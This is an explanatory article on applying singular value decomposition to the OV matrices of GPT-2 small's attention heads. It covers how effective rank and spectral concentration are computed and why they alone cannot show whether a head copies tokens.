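# Singular value decomposition of attention heads' OV matrices: what spectral concentration and effective rank show about a head's function

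## Attention heads and the matrix that moves information

Singular value decomposition is a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts. Since about 2022, researchers have used it to study attention heads, the units in a transformer language model that carry information from one word of a text to another. Each head carries this information through a single matrix of learned numbers, its OV matrix. The research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and internal computations. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers have studied its heads in unusual detail, which makes it useful for checking whether a method works.

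### From text to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each with its own number. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2*, "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995. With a space in front, the first number changes to 18435 because GPT-2 treats the space as part of the word.

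An embedding matrix then gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each position. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers reads from the stream, computes an update and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of its starting value and all earlier layers' updates. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

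The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no inherent meaning. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which can be any mixture of the 768 coordinates.

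Each layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes information within one position, while attention moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). If a text ends in "John gave a drink to" and the next word should be "Mary", the residual stream at "to" starts with no information about Mary, so at least one attention head has to move it there from an earlier position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. In the usual notation, heads and layers are both numbered from zero, and head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

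### Where a head looks and what it writes

An attention head determines how much weight each earlier position gets and what information it moves from those positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that separate matrices perform these two functions.

The QK matrix determines which tokens a head attends to. It is the product W_Qᵀ W_K of the head's query and key matrices. If x_i is the stream vector at position i, the head's score from position i back to position j is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, which GPT-2 divides by 8, the square root of the head's size. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into weights A_ij that add up to 1. These weights are the attention pattern, and a head attends to a token when it gives that token a large weight.

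What the head writes takes three steps:

1. The value matrix W_V turns each stream vector x_j into a shorter value vector.
2. The head averages the value vectors, using the attention weights A_ij.
3. The output matrix W_O turns that average back into a vector of full length, and the head adds it to the stream at position i.

Put together, the head's output at position i is

Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

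The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix. If a head at the word "to" gives a weight of 0.9 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", it writes 0.9 times the OV matrix applied to Mary's vector, plus 0.1 times the same matrix applied to John's.

That sum is not linear in the stream vectors, because the weights A_ij also depend on them through a softmax. Elhage and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once on some text, saving every attention pattern, and then running it again with the saved patterns forced into place. In the second run the QK matrices have no influence, and if the model has only attention layers, its logits are a linear function of the tokens. GPT-2 small also has MLPs, which are not linear, so the whole model does not become linear, but each attention head does. With the head's pattern frozen, doubling x_j doubles what the head carries over from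 position j, and the sum of two vectors gives the sum of their outputs. One matrix therefore describes everything the head can move once its attention pattern is fixed.

Normalisation and biases complicate this account in a real model. GPT-2 normalises each stream vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues note that most of this step is a fixed linear operation that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The rest is division by a scale that differs from token to token, which changes how much the head writes but not the direction. Biases are constants that the model adds along the way. One can absorb them into an enlarged matrix by giving every vector an extra coordinate that always equals one. *Beyond Components* (2025), which applies singular value decomposition to whole transformer circuits, uses this enlarged matrix, so its decomposition is not quite that of W_O W_V alone.

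Because the two matrices are separate, the OV matrix acts on the token that the head attends to without access to the token it writes to. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head, in a one-layer model, that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the attended token is "keep" in each case and the OV matrix produces the same output for it whether the head writes to "in" or "at".

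The OV matrix is also much simpler than its size suggests. In GPT-2 small, W_V maps 768 numbers to 64, and W_O maps those 64 back to 768. Their product is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its output is computed from only those 64 numbers, and any information W_V discards is lost. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so the OV matrix has rank at most 64. This limit comes from the architecture and applies to all 144 heads even before training, so it isn't evidence of what a particular head does.

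Nobody can read an OV matrix by eye. Multiplying it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. Elhage and colleagues put the table at about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. They had no settled way to summarise it, but were optimistic that the right matrix decomposition would help.

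### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of simple operations. Each one measures how much of the input vector lies along one direction, multiplies that amount by a number, and writes the result along another direction.

Take the 2 by 2 matrix with first row (0, 3) and second row (1, 0). It turns the vector (a, b) into (3b, a). Its decomposition has two parts:

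- Read the direction (0, 1), multiply by 3, write along (1, 0).
- Read the direction (1, 0), multiply by 1, write along (0, 1).

For the input (2, 5), the component along the first part's input direction is 5, and that part outputs (15, 0). The component along the second part's input direction is 2, and that part outputs (0, 2). The outputs add up to (15, 2), the same result as applying the matrix directly.

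For an OV matrix the general form is

OV = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here v_i is a read direction, u_i is a write direction, and the singular value σ_i is the strength of the connection between them. All the directions have length one, and the read directions are at right angles to one another, as are the write directions. Each term σ_i u_i v_iᵀ is a component of the head. A component's label adds a third number to the head's label, so 9.6.2 is component 2 of head 9.6, again counting from zero. The spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest.

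Papers differ on whether the left or the right singular vectors are the ones a head reads. The formula above multiplies column vectors from the left, so the head reads the right singular vectors and writes the left ones. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, multiplies row vectors from the right, which swaps the two roles. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), which studies how heads in GPT-2 small pass signals to one another, also uses row vectors. The two conventions are mathematically equivalent, but a reader who confuses them will mistake a head's inputs for its outputs.

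In GPT-2 small, at most 64 of an OV matrix's 768 singular values can be nonzero. If a residual stream vector is orthogonal to all 64 read directions, the head writes nothing from that position, whatever its attention weight there. The 64 components may be about equally strong, or a few may be much stronger than the rest, which is called spectral concentration. Effective rank is a single number that estimates how many components matter.

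### Heads with names

To ask whether a spectrum shows what a head does, one needs heads whose function is known from other evidence. Several types have names.

A copying head raises the probability of the token it attends to. An induction head is a copying head that attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Given the sequence A, B, and later A again, it raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help.

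The other names come from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The rule is to output the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

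To find the heads responsible, they replaced what a head sends along a given route with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, the route mattered. They found a circuit of 26 heads. The name mover heads at the end of the circuit, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend from the last position to the earlier names and copy the correct one to the output. They copy Mary rather than John because the inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, make them attend less to the repeated name. The inhibition heads get their information from earlier heads that detect the repetition.

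Wang and colleagues also tested the copying claim directly on the OV matrix. They took the stream vector of a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the names' logits. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these negative name movers scored 98% on the test, against 12% for an average head.

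Inhibition heads, by contrast, write into the queries of the name movers. Their output mostly encodes the position of the repeated name and, more weakly, its identity, so we would not expect multiplying it by the unembedding to produce a name. An OV matrix can therefore have a clear function that has little to do with any particular output word.

These labels are useful but rough. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads do something other than their textbook job, since the inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to a position. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some induction heads copy whole words or concepts, while others copy single tokens. The circuit is also incomplete. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, replaced the output of all heads outside the circuit with averages and compared its answers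 with the full model's. The two agreed on more than 97% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. In a separate test, restoring some of the omitted heads at certain positions raised agreement on the prompts the model gets wrong from about 14% to 75%, so unlabeled heads clearly contribute to the task. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, object to naming heads one at a time, partly because a single head can have several functions. A label like "name mover" records what a head did on one kind of sentence. For many of these heads, such a label is the best available standard for judging whether the spectrum matches the function, so errors in the label limit how much any match can show.

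### What a dominant component might mean

Research on the singular value decomposition of attention heads' weights has grown quickly. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) surveys papers that trace signals between heads through a few singular directions, look for several functions within one matrix, or translate singular vectors into words. If the spectrum alone were enough to identify a head's function, one could sort a model's heads by function without running the model on any text, which would take less computation than any of these methods.

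*Beyond Components* treats separate singular directions as separate computations inside a head. On that view, a head with one dominant component should have one main job. That job might be copying, which is among the simplest a head can have, but a concentrated spectrum alone doesn't establish this.

A singular value only measures how strongly a head would respond to a direction if the input contained it. If the input to the 2 by 2 matrix above is (5, 0), the component with strength 3 contributes nothing, and the whole output comes from the weaker one. Cho and colleagues describe a similar condition for real heads: information passes between two tokens only if they match the strong directions of the QK matrix and the attended token also matches a strong read direction of the OV matrix. The spectrum of the OV matrix doesn't show which tokens the head attends to, what information those tokens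 carry, or which later parts of the model use the result. If a few singular values dominate a head's OV matrix, does that show that the head copies, that it does one simple thing, or nothing about its function?

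## Computing the decomposition and measuring concentration

A model's weight files store each head's OV matrix as two factors, W_V and W_O. To measure how concentrated a head's spectrum is, one has to multiply the factors, decide how to handle the normalisation and biases around them, and choose a formula that reduces the 64 singular values to one number. All of these steps can change the result.

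### Why the product and not its factors

It would be simpler to decompose W_V or W_O alone, but their singular values aren't properties of the head. Let R be any invertible 64 by 64 matrix, meaning that a second matrix, R⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace W_V with R W_V, and W_O with W_O R⁻¹. The new product is

(W_O R⁻¹)(R W_V) = W_O W_V

so the head writes exactly what it wrote before. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the same argument with the matrices in the same order. The matrix R only changes how the head represents its 64 internal numbers between reading and writing, and no other part of the model has access to those numbers.

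The factors' spectra do change. The earlier 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has singular values 3 and 1. If W_V is the identity matrix and W_O is this matrix, then W_V has the flat spectrum (1, 1) and W_O has (3, 1). A diagonal R with entries 1 and 3 swaps the two spectra. With entries 1 and 300, W_V has the spectrum (300, 1) and looks nearly rank-one, although the head is unchanged.

The same change can give W_V any spectrum of positive singular values. If W_V has full rank, it equals L Q, where L is an invertible 64 by 64 matrix and the rows of Q are orthonormal. Let R = D L⁻¹, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. Then R W_V = D Q, whose singular values are the diagonal entries of D. Two models that give the same outputs on every text can therefore have value matrices with any two such spectra.

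The product doesn't have this problem. Conversely, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the weights of two attention layers that give the same output for every input can differ only by invertible changes inside each head and by the order of the heads. The proof requires that the QK and OV products have the full rank their shape allows, and that no two heads in a layer share a QK matrix. Under those conditions, a head's QK and OV matrices fully determine what it computes.

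Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested a related measurement, the size of a head's gradients, which people use to decide which heads to remove from a model. Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of an ELECTRA text classifier without changing its predictions, and selected 22 heads for removal before and after the rescaling. Four of the 22 differed, and the two pruned models scored 50.92% and 94.84% on a sentiment test. That was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and it concerns gradients, but the problem is the same because the measurement depends on how the model happens to divide a product into factors.

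Kim also found that eight public models already have paired matrices of unequal size, although the imbalance is mild enough that multiplying the matrices by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would remove it. Multiplying a matrix by a single factor doesn't change its concentration, because all its singular values scale equally. R distorts the concentration of W_V only if it stretches some internal directions more than others. Kim's figures don't show whether training does this, but the architecture allows it.

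R doesn't change the set of directions that W_O can write to or the set that W_V can read. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares heads by these sets, so its main results don't depend on R. An appendix also gives the effective rank of W_V and W_O separately, to check that the weights use all 64 dimensions. R can change effective rank, though it preserves exact rank, so those figures describe GPT-2's stored weights and can't be used as the effective rank of its OV matrices.

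Other numbers computed from the products are also independent of R. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, lists the singular values of W_O W_V among them but tests a different number, which measures how strongly a head's QK matrix changes with the distance between two tokens in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys. Across four models, the correlation between this number and a head's induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were always within the lowest 30% of heads, although other heads had low values too. A number computed from weights alone can therefore tell us something about a head's function, but Bento's result concerns where a head attends and doesn't carry over to the OV matrix.

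### From two thin matrices to one spectrum

Multiplying out the 768 by 768 matrix and giving it to a standard routine works, but most of the computation goes into 704 singular values that are zero by construction and come back as tiny rounding errors. A better method uses QR factorisation, which writes a tall matrix as Q T, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and T is a small triangular matrix.

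1. Factor W_O as Q_O T_O, and the transpose of W_V as Q_V T_V. Both Q matrices are 768 by 64, and both T matrices are 64 by 64.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get the core, C = T_O T_Vᵀ. The OV matrix is then Q_O C Q_Vᵀ.
3. Decompose the core: C = A Σ Bᵀ.
4. Map back to full length. The write directions are the columns of Q_O A, the read directions are the columns of Q_V B, and the singular values are the diagonal entries of Σ.

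The last step works because multiplying by Q_O or Q_V preserves lengths and angles, so directions that are perpendicular in the 64-dimensional core stay perpendicular in the residual stream. The result is the exact decomposition of the full matrix. The number of operations grows roughly with 768 × 64² instead of 768³, a reduction of about 144 times before constant factors.

In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) used QR factorisation in 64-bit arithmetic to compute the singular values of QK matrices in five models. The same steps work for QK and OV matrices because both are products of two thin matrices.

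A shortcut that avoids QR is to compute the eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix (W_OᵀW_O)(W_V W_Vᵀ) and take their square roots, which are the singular values. But working with squared singular values loses precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, singular values smaller than roughly 1/4,000 of the largest are lost to rounding error. This hardly affects a head's strongest components, but it can affect a count of the nonzero components.

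A matrix has only one spectrum, but its singular directions are not fully determined. Reversing the signs of u_i and v_i together leaves the component the same, so the sign of a single direction has no meaning. If two singular values are equal, applying the same rotation to their read directions and their write directions gives an equally valid decomposition. With the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1), the first component is well defined, but the other three can be chosen in many ways. When singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their directions by a large angle.

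### Choices that change the spectrum

The invariance under R applies only inside the head. Several reasonable definitions of the head's input and output still give different spectra for the same model.

Folding the normalisation scales into the value matrix can change the measured concentration. Before a residual stream vector enters a head in GPT-2, the model subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ and adds a learned constant β. Folding in the multiplication replaces W_V with W_V D_γ, where D_γ is the diagonal matrix of the scales. The model's output stays the same, but the singular values change. For example, the OV matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has singular values 3 and 1. If the scales are 3 and 1, the folded matrix has rows (0, 3) and (3, 0), and its singular values are both 3, so the spectrum is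 no longer concentrated.

Folding makes the singular values easier to interpret. After LayerNorm's first two operations, every stream vector in GPT-2 small has the same length, √768 or about 27.7. A folded OV matrix therefore receives inputs of equal length, and each of its components can write at most 27.7 times its singular value. Without folding, the singular values leave out γ's effect on the head's sensitivity to its input. One can also remove from W_O whatever it writes equally to all 768 coordinates, because every later normalisation subtracts that part.

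*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* shows how much this preprocessing can matter. The paper ranks pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by composition score, an older measure of how strongly one head's output feeds another, in which directions with large singular values count for more. It compares the top 20 pairs for each of three kinds of connection before and after preprocessing. Only 16 of the 60 pairs remained, whereas the projection kernel, which ignores singular values, kept 57. The composition score kept 11 of the 20 pairs for connections from one head's OV matrix to another's, but only 5 of the 40 for connections involving query or key weights. These are scores for pairs of heads, and the spectrum of a single OV matrix may be more stable.

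TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use to load models, applied this preprocessing by default in version 2.16.1, from June 2025. Version 3.0.0, from April 2026, added a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the preprocessing, and version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September 2026. Researchers who follow the same published method with different versions can decompose different matrices without noticing.

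An analysis of what a head moves between tokens can leave out the biases. The head adds its value bias b_V to every value vector, and its attention weights sum to 1, so the weighted average contains b_V exactly once, whatever the head attends to. The head's output therefore always includes the constant W_O b_V, which contains no information about any token. The layer's output bias b_O is also constant.

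*Beyond Components* includes the value and output biases by adding a column to the OV matrix. In column-vector form, this column is W_O b_V + b_O/12, and it multiplies an input coordinate that always equals one. Because b_O belongs to the whole layer, the paper divides it equally among the 12 heads. The augmented matrix has rank 65 instead of 64. The extra dimension must come from b_O/12, because W_O can already write in the direction of W_O b_V.

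Adding a column never lowers a singular value, but it can make a spectrum look more concentrated. If the head in the 2 by 2 example also has the constant output (4, 0), the augmented matrix has rows (0, 3, 4) and (1, 0, 0), and its singular values are 5 and 1 instead of 3 and 1. The strongest read direction is now (0, 0.6, 0.8), which lies mostly along the constant coordinate. A strong first component in an augmented matrix may therefore partly describe something the head writes regardless of the text. The equal split of b_O is also only a convention, since any other split would give the same model but different spectra.

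Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key matrix and a value matrix but keep their own query matrices and their own parts of the output matrix. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) gives the formal definition. Each head still has its own OV matrix, the product of its own W_O and the shared W_V, and one can decompose it as before. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that all heads in a group have to share a single R. This R can still give the shared W_V any spectrum, so decomposing W_V alone is still a mistake.

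Heads that share a value matrix read from the same small set of directions, so their spectra aren't statistically independent. If a layer has 32 heads but only 8 value matrices, a correlation across the 32 heads is weaker evidence than the same correlation across 32 independent heads.

The last choice is whether to decompose the head's action on the residual stream or on the vocabulary. The product W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix, gives the effect of each attended token on each logit. This matrix is huge, but the QR method can decompose it without forming it, by using W_U W_O in place of W_O and W_V W_E in place of W_V.

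Singular values measure strength differently in the two bases. In the residual stream, a singular value is the length of the output for an input of length one, and all 768 dimensions count equally. Rotating the stream doesn't change the singular values, because rotations preserve length. In the token basis, a read direction counts for more if token embeddings differ a lot along it or share a large average component along it, and a write direction counts for more if it moves many logits. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so any unevenness in that matrix affects both the read and write directions.

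The token basis is the more natural choice for a head that reads token identities and writes directly to the output. It suits an inhibition head badly, because such a head writes for later heads to read. The token basis also gives a rare word fragment the same weight as "the". The spectrum in this basis depends on whether one subtracts the average from the unembedding vectors. Either choice is valid, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Neither basis accounts for the vectors that a head receives on real text, which would give a third way of weighting the directions.

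### Formulas for concentration

Once the matrix is fixed, there are several ways to summarise its spectrum. Most of them start by turning the singular values into shares that add up to 1. One can use the singular values themselves or their squares:

p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

q_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

If the input is random and equally spread over all directions, q_i, which is computed from the squared singular values, is the fraction of the output's average squared length that comes from component i. The unsquared shares p_i have no such interpretation, and they give weak components more influence.

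The common measures are:

- Effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k.
- The participation ratio is (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴, which equals 1 / Σ q_i².
- Stable rank is Σ σ_i² / σ_1², or 1 / q_1, so it depends only on the share of the strongest component.
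- The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares, usually of squares.
- Threshold rank is the smallest number of components whose shares add up to a chosen level, such as 90%.

For a head with singular values (10, 1, 1, 1), the effective rank depends on whether the shares are computed from the singular values or from their squares. The singular values sum to 13, so the shares are 10/13 and three times 1/13. Their entropy is 0.794, which gives an effective rank of e^0.794, or 2.21. The squares sum to 103, so the shares are 100/103 and three times 1/103. Their entropy is 0.164, which gives an effective rank of 1.18. The participation ratio is 103²/10,003, or 1.06, and the stable rank is 103/100, or 1.03. All these numbers are correct, but a reader who sees 2.21 in one paper and 1.03 in another might conclude that the heads differ, even though the spectrum is the same.

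The measures differ much more when a spectrum has a strong component and a long tail of weak ones. The table compares the example with a 64-value spectrum of this kind and with a spectrum of only four values, all equal.

| Measure | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 10, then 63 ones | Four equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, singular values | 2.21 | 53.3 | 4 |
| Effective rank, squares | 1.18 | 9.66 | 4 |
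| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 2.64 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.63 | 4 |
| Share of the top component, squares | 97.1% | 61.3% | 25% |
| Threshold rank at 90%, squares | 1 | 48 | 4 |

The spectrum in the middle column is close to a single component by stable rank, but it uses most of its 64 dimensions by effective rank. The order of the heads also depends on the formula. The middle spectrum is more concentrated than four equal values by the participation ratio and stable rank, but less concentrated by both versions of effective rank. No conversion factor can remove these disagreements, because each formula weights the tail differently. For any spectrum, stable rank is the lowest of the first four measures in the table, followed by the participation ratio, effective rank on squares and effective rank on singular values, with ties only when all the nonzero values are equal.

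Papers use "effective rank" for different quantities. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* defines it on plain singular values and credits the formula to Roy and Vetterli (2007). *B02 — Effective Rank*, a page on Mechanistic Validity, a website describing tests for claims about circuits, uses the name for the version on squared singular values. Lee uses it for threshold rank on squared singular values, which depends heavily on the threshold chosen. For the median QK matrix in GPT-2, the count rises from 40 at 80% to 61 at 99%. *Beyond Components* uses it for the number of nonzero singular values, 64 or 65. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula and treat normalisation, biases and the choice of basis the same way.

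None of these measures depends on the overall size of the matrix, so a head can have a very concentrated spectrum and still write almost nothing. Mechanistic Validity warns that a low-rank head may be irrelevant to a task while a high-rank head may be critical, but it also treats lower effective rank as a sign of a simpler linear operation. That is reasonable as a description of the matrix, but the number of strong directions doesn't determine how many functions the head uses them for.

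It is safer to publish the whole spectrum, or at least one measure that emphasises the largest singular values and one that is sensitive to the tail. For example, a stable rank of 1.63 and an effective rank of 53.3 together suggest one strong component and a long tail, which neither number does alone.

### What a random head looks like

An effective rank of 40 seems low if the maximum is 768 but moderate if it is 64, so the measure needs a reference point. The useful comparison is with an untrained head of the same shape.

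A 768 by 768 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers is a poor baseline for OV matrices in GPT-2 small because its rank is too high. Its participation ratio is about 384, half the number of dimensions, while an OV matrix's cannot exceed 64 because each head has only 64 internal dimensions. Every head would look highly concentrated against this baseline simply because of that limit.

A single 768 by 64 Gaussian matrix has the same rank as an OV matrix, but its spectrum is still too flat for comparison. Its columns are not exactly perpendicular, so its singular values are somewhat unequal, with the largest about 1.8 times the smallest. An OV matrix is the product of two factors of this size, and unevenness in both affects its spectrum. If the factors are independent Gaussian matrices, the product's largest singular value is a little more than twice its smallest nonzero one.

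The participation ratio has a simple approximation in each case. Let k be the head size and d the width of the residual stream. From the expected values of Σ σ_i² and Σ σ_i⁴, one gets

k / (1 + k/d) for a single factor

k / (1 + 2k/d) for the product

In GPT-2 small, k/d is 1/12, so the random baseline for the participation ratio is about 59 using the single factor and 55 using the product. A trained head with a participation ratio of 55 would look slightly concentrated compared with the first baseline and ordinary compared with the second. In a model with a head size of 128 and a residual stream width of 4,096, the product baseline is about 120 out of 128. Random heads have flatter spectra in that model, so the same percentage of the maximum can be ordinary in one model and concentrated in another.

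The reference value also depends on the measure. For a product of two random matrices with GPT-2 small's dimensions, large-matrix approximations give an effective rank of about 63 when computed from the singular values and 59 from their squares, but a stable rank of about 32. A stable rank of 32 out of 64 in a trained head therefore doesn't by itself show that a few directions dominate, because a head with random weights has about the same value.

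One can draw a few hundred pairs of random factors, multiply each pair, and compute the chosen measure for each product. The overall scale of the random entries doesn't affect the measures, but the products need the same processing as the trained head. If the analysis folds γ into W_V, it should also fold the same γ into the random value matrices. In the token basis, the random product goes between the model's W_U and W_E, because uneven embeddings can make even a random head look concentrated. With grouped-query attention, the random heads in a group should share a value matrix.

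If a baseline combines one head's W_O with another head's W_V, its spectrum depends on how the model happens to store its weights. Each head can have its own R, and the two heads' choices of R don't cancel in the mixed product. Inserting a random rotation between a head's own W_V and W_O causes the same problem. Building the baseline from independent random factors avoids it.

Falling outside the random range is only weak evidence that a head is unusual. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compared overlaps between heads' weights with a formula for random subspaces, and found that even the kind of pairing closest to random had a visibly different spread from the one the formula predicts. The paper therefore advises caution with significance tests against that formula, and recommends a baseline based on the observed weights for comparing kinds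 of pairing. For OV spectra, comparison with the random product can show that training has concentrated a head's spectrum, but testing whether copying heads are unusually concentrated requires comparing them with other trained heads in the same model.

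## What singular values can and cannot say about copying

*B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, another page on the Mechanistic Validity website, gives a rule of thumb relating the shape of a head's spectrum to its function. A head that performs one interpretable operation, such as copying the previous token, should have one or two dominant singular values, while a head that performs several at once should have a flatter spectrum. *B03 — OV / QK Decomposition*, from the same website, adds that a flat OV "eigenspectrum" suggests a distributed transformation, which makes it harder to assign the head a single role.

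The rule is about simplicity in general, but its example is copying, which is easier to check because it has a fairly clear mathematical meaning. If a head copies, attending to a token raises that token's logit relative to the others. A few small matrices are enough to compare this property with the singular values.

### One spectrum, three functions

Take a model with only four tokens, and write a head's effect on the logits as a 4 by 4 matrix. Column j lists what the head adds to each logit when it attends to token j. Here are three possible heads:

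- The copying matrix is diag(1, 1, 0, 0), with those four numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attending to token 1 raises the logit of token 1, and attending to token 2 raises the logit of token 2.
- The suppressing matrix is diag(−1, −1, 0, 0). Attending to either token lowers that token's own logit.
- The relabelling matrix sends token 1 to token 3 and token 2 to token 4. Attending to token 1 raises the logit of token 3 and leaves the logit of token 1 alone.

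All three matrices have the singular values 1, 1, 0 and 0. Singular values are never negative, so the minus signs of the suppressing matrix appear in its write directions. Effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all equal 2 for each matrix. A researcher with only the spectra couldn't tell which head copies.

The same thing happens at full size. If Q is any rotation of the residual stream, then

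Q · OV = Σ σ_i (Q u_i) v_iᵀ

Rotating the output of a head's OV matrix changes the directions it writes along, but not its singular values or the directions it reads from. So for every copying head, there is a possible head with the same singular values that writes something unrelated to what it reads. Any formula for concentration that uses only the singular values gives the same number for both heads, so a better formula of this kind wouldn't distinguish them.

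Trained models also contain relabelling heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes successor heads, which attend to an item such as "Monday", "January" or "one" and raise the logit of the next item in the sequence. An idealised successor head for the days of the week would map each day to the next, and Sunday to Monday. Its seven singular values would all equal 1, as they would for a head that copied the seven days perfectly.

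### Matching the read and write directions

The difference between the three heads lies in how the read directions relate to the write directions. In the copying matrix each write direction equals its read direction. In the suppressing matrix it is the exact opposite, and in the relabelling matrix the two are at right angles. The trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, combines these relationships into one number:

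trace(OV) = Σ σ_i (u_i · v_i)

This follows because the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, and the trace of u_i v_iᵀ is the dot product u_i · v_i. Both vectors have length one, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The trace is 2 for the copying matrix, −2 for the suppressing matrix and 0 for the relabelling matrix.

Dividing the trace by Σ σ_i gives an average cosine between −1 and 1, weighted by component strength. In GPT-2 small, two random directions in the 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, and averaging over 64 components of similar strength reduces the typical size to about 0.005. Even an average cosine of 0.2 would therefore be far outside the range for random weights.

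A trace in the residual stream only measures whether the head writes back the same direction that it read. This isn't quite the same as copying a token, because a model can use one vector to represent an incoming token and a different vector to raise that token's logit. The relevant matrix for token copying is the product in the token basis,

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Its trace is

trace(M) = Σ σ_i (v_iᵀ W_E)(W_U u_i)

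The first bracket lists how strongly each token's embedding lies along the read direction, and the second lists how much the write direction raises each token's logit. If the two lists agree, the component contributes to copying, even if u_i and v_i are orthogonal in the residual stream. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a head can therefore copy tokens even when the average cosine between u_i and v_i is near zero.

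GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, but its first MLP changes each token's vector before most heads read it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) removed the original embedding from the residual stream just after this MLP and measured the model's loss, its average prediction error, on 3,000 documents. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers make little use of the original embedding. The paper therefore uses the first MLP's output for each token in place of W_E. Otherwise, a test of a later head would use vectors that the head hardly ever receives.

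### The eigenvalue test

Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of M to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector of M represents a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture.

An eigenvector usually gives some words positive weights and others negative weights, so it often describes a contrast between two groups, such as singular and plural words. A positive eigenvalue then means that attending to words in one group raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other. This can happen even if the matrix doesn't copy any individual word exactly.

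The score is

Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues. It is 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues, which involve rotation, come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the total is always a real number. Papers often describe the score as the fraction of positive eigenvalues, but it weights them by size and can be negative. Eigenvalues of 5, −1 and −1 give 3/7, or about 0.43, although only one of the three is positive.

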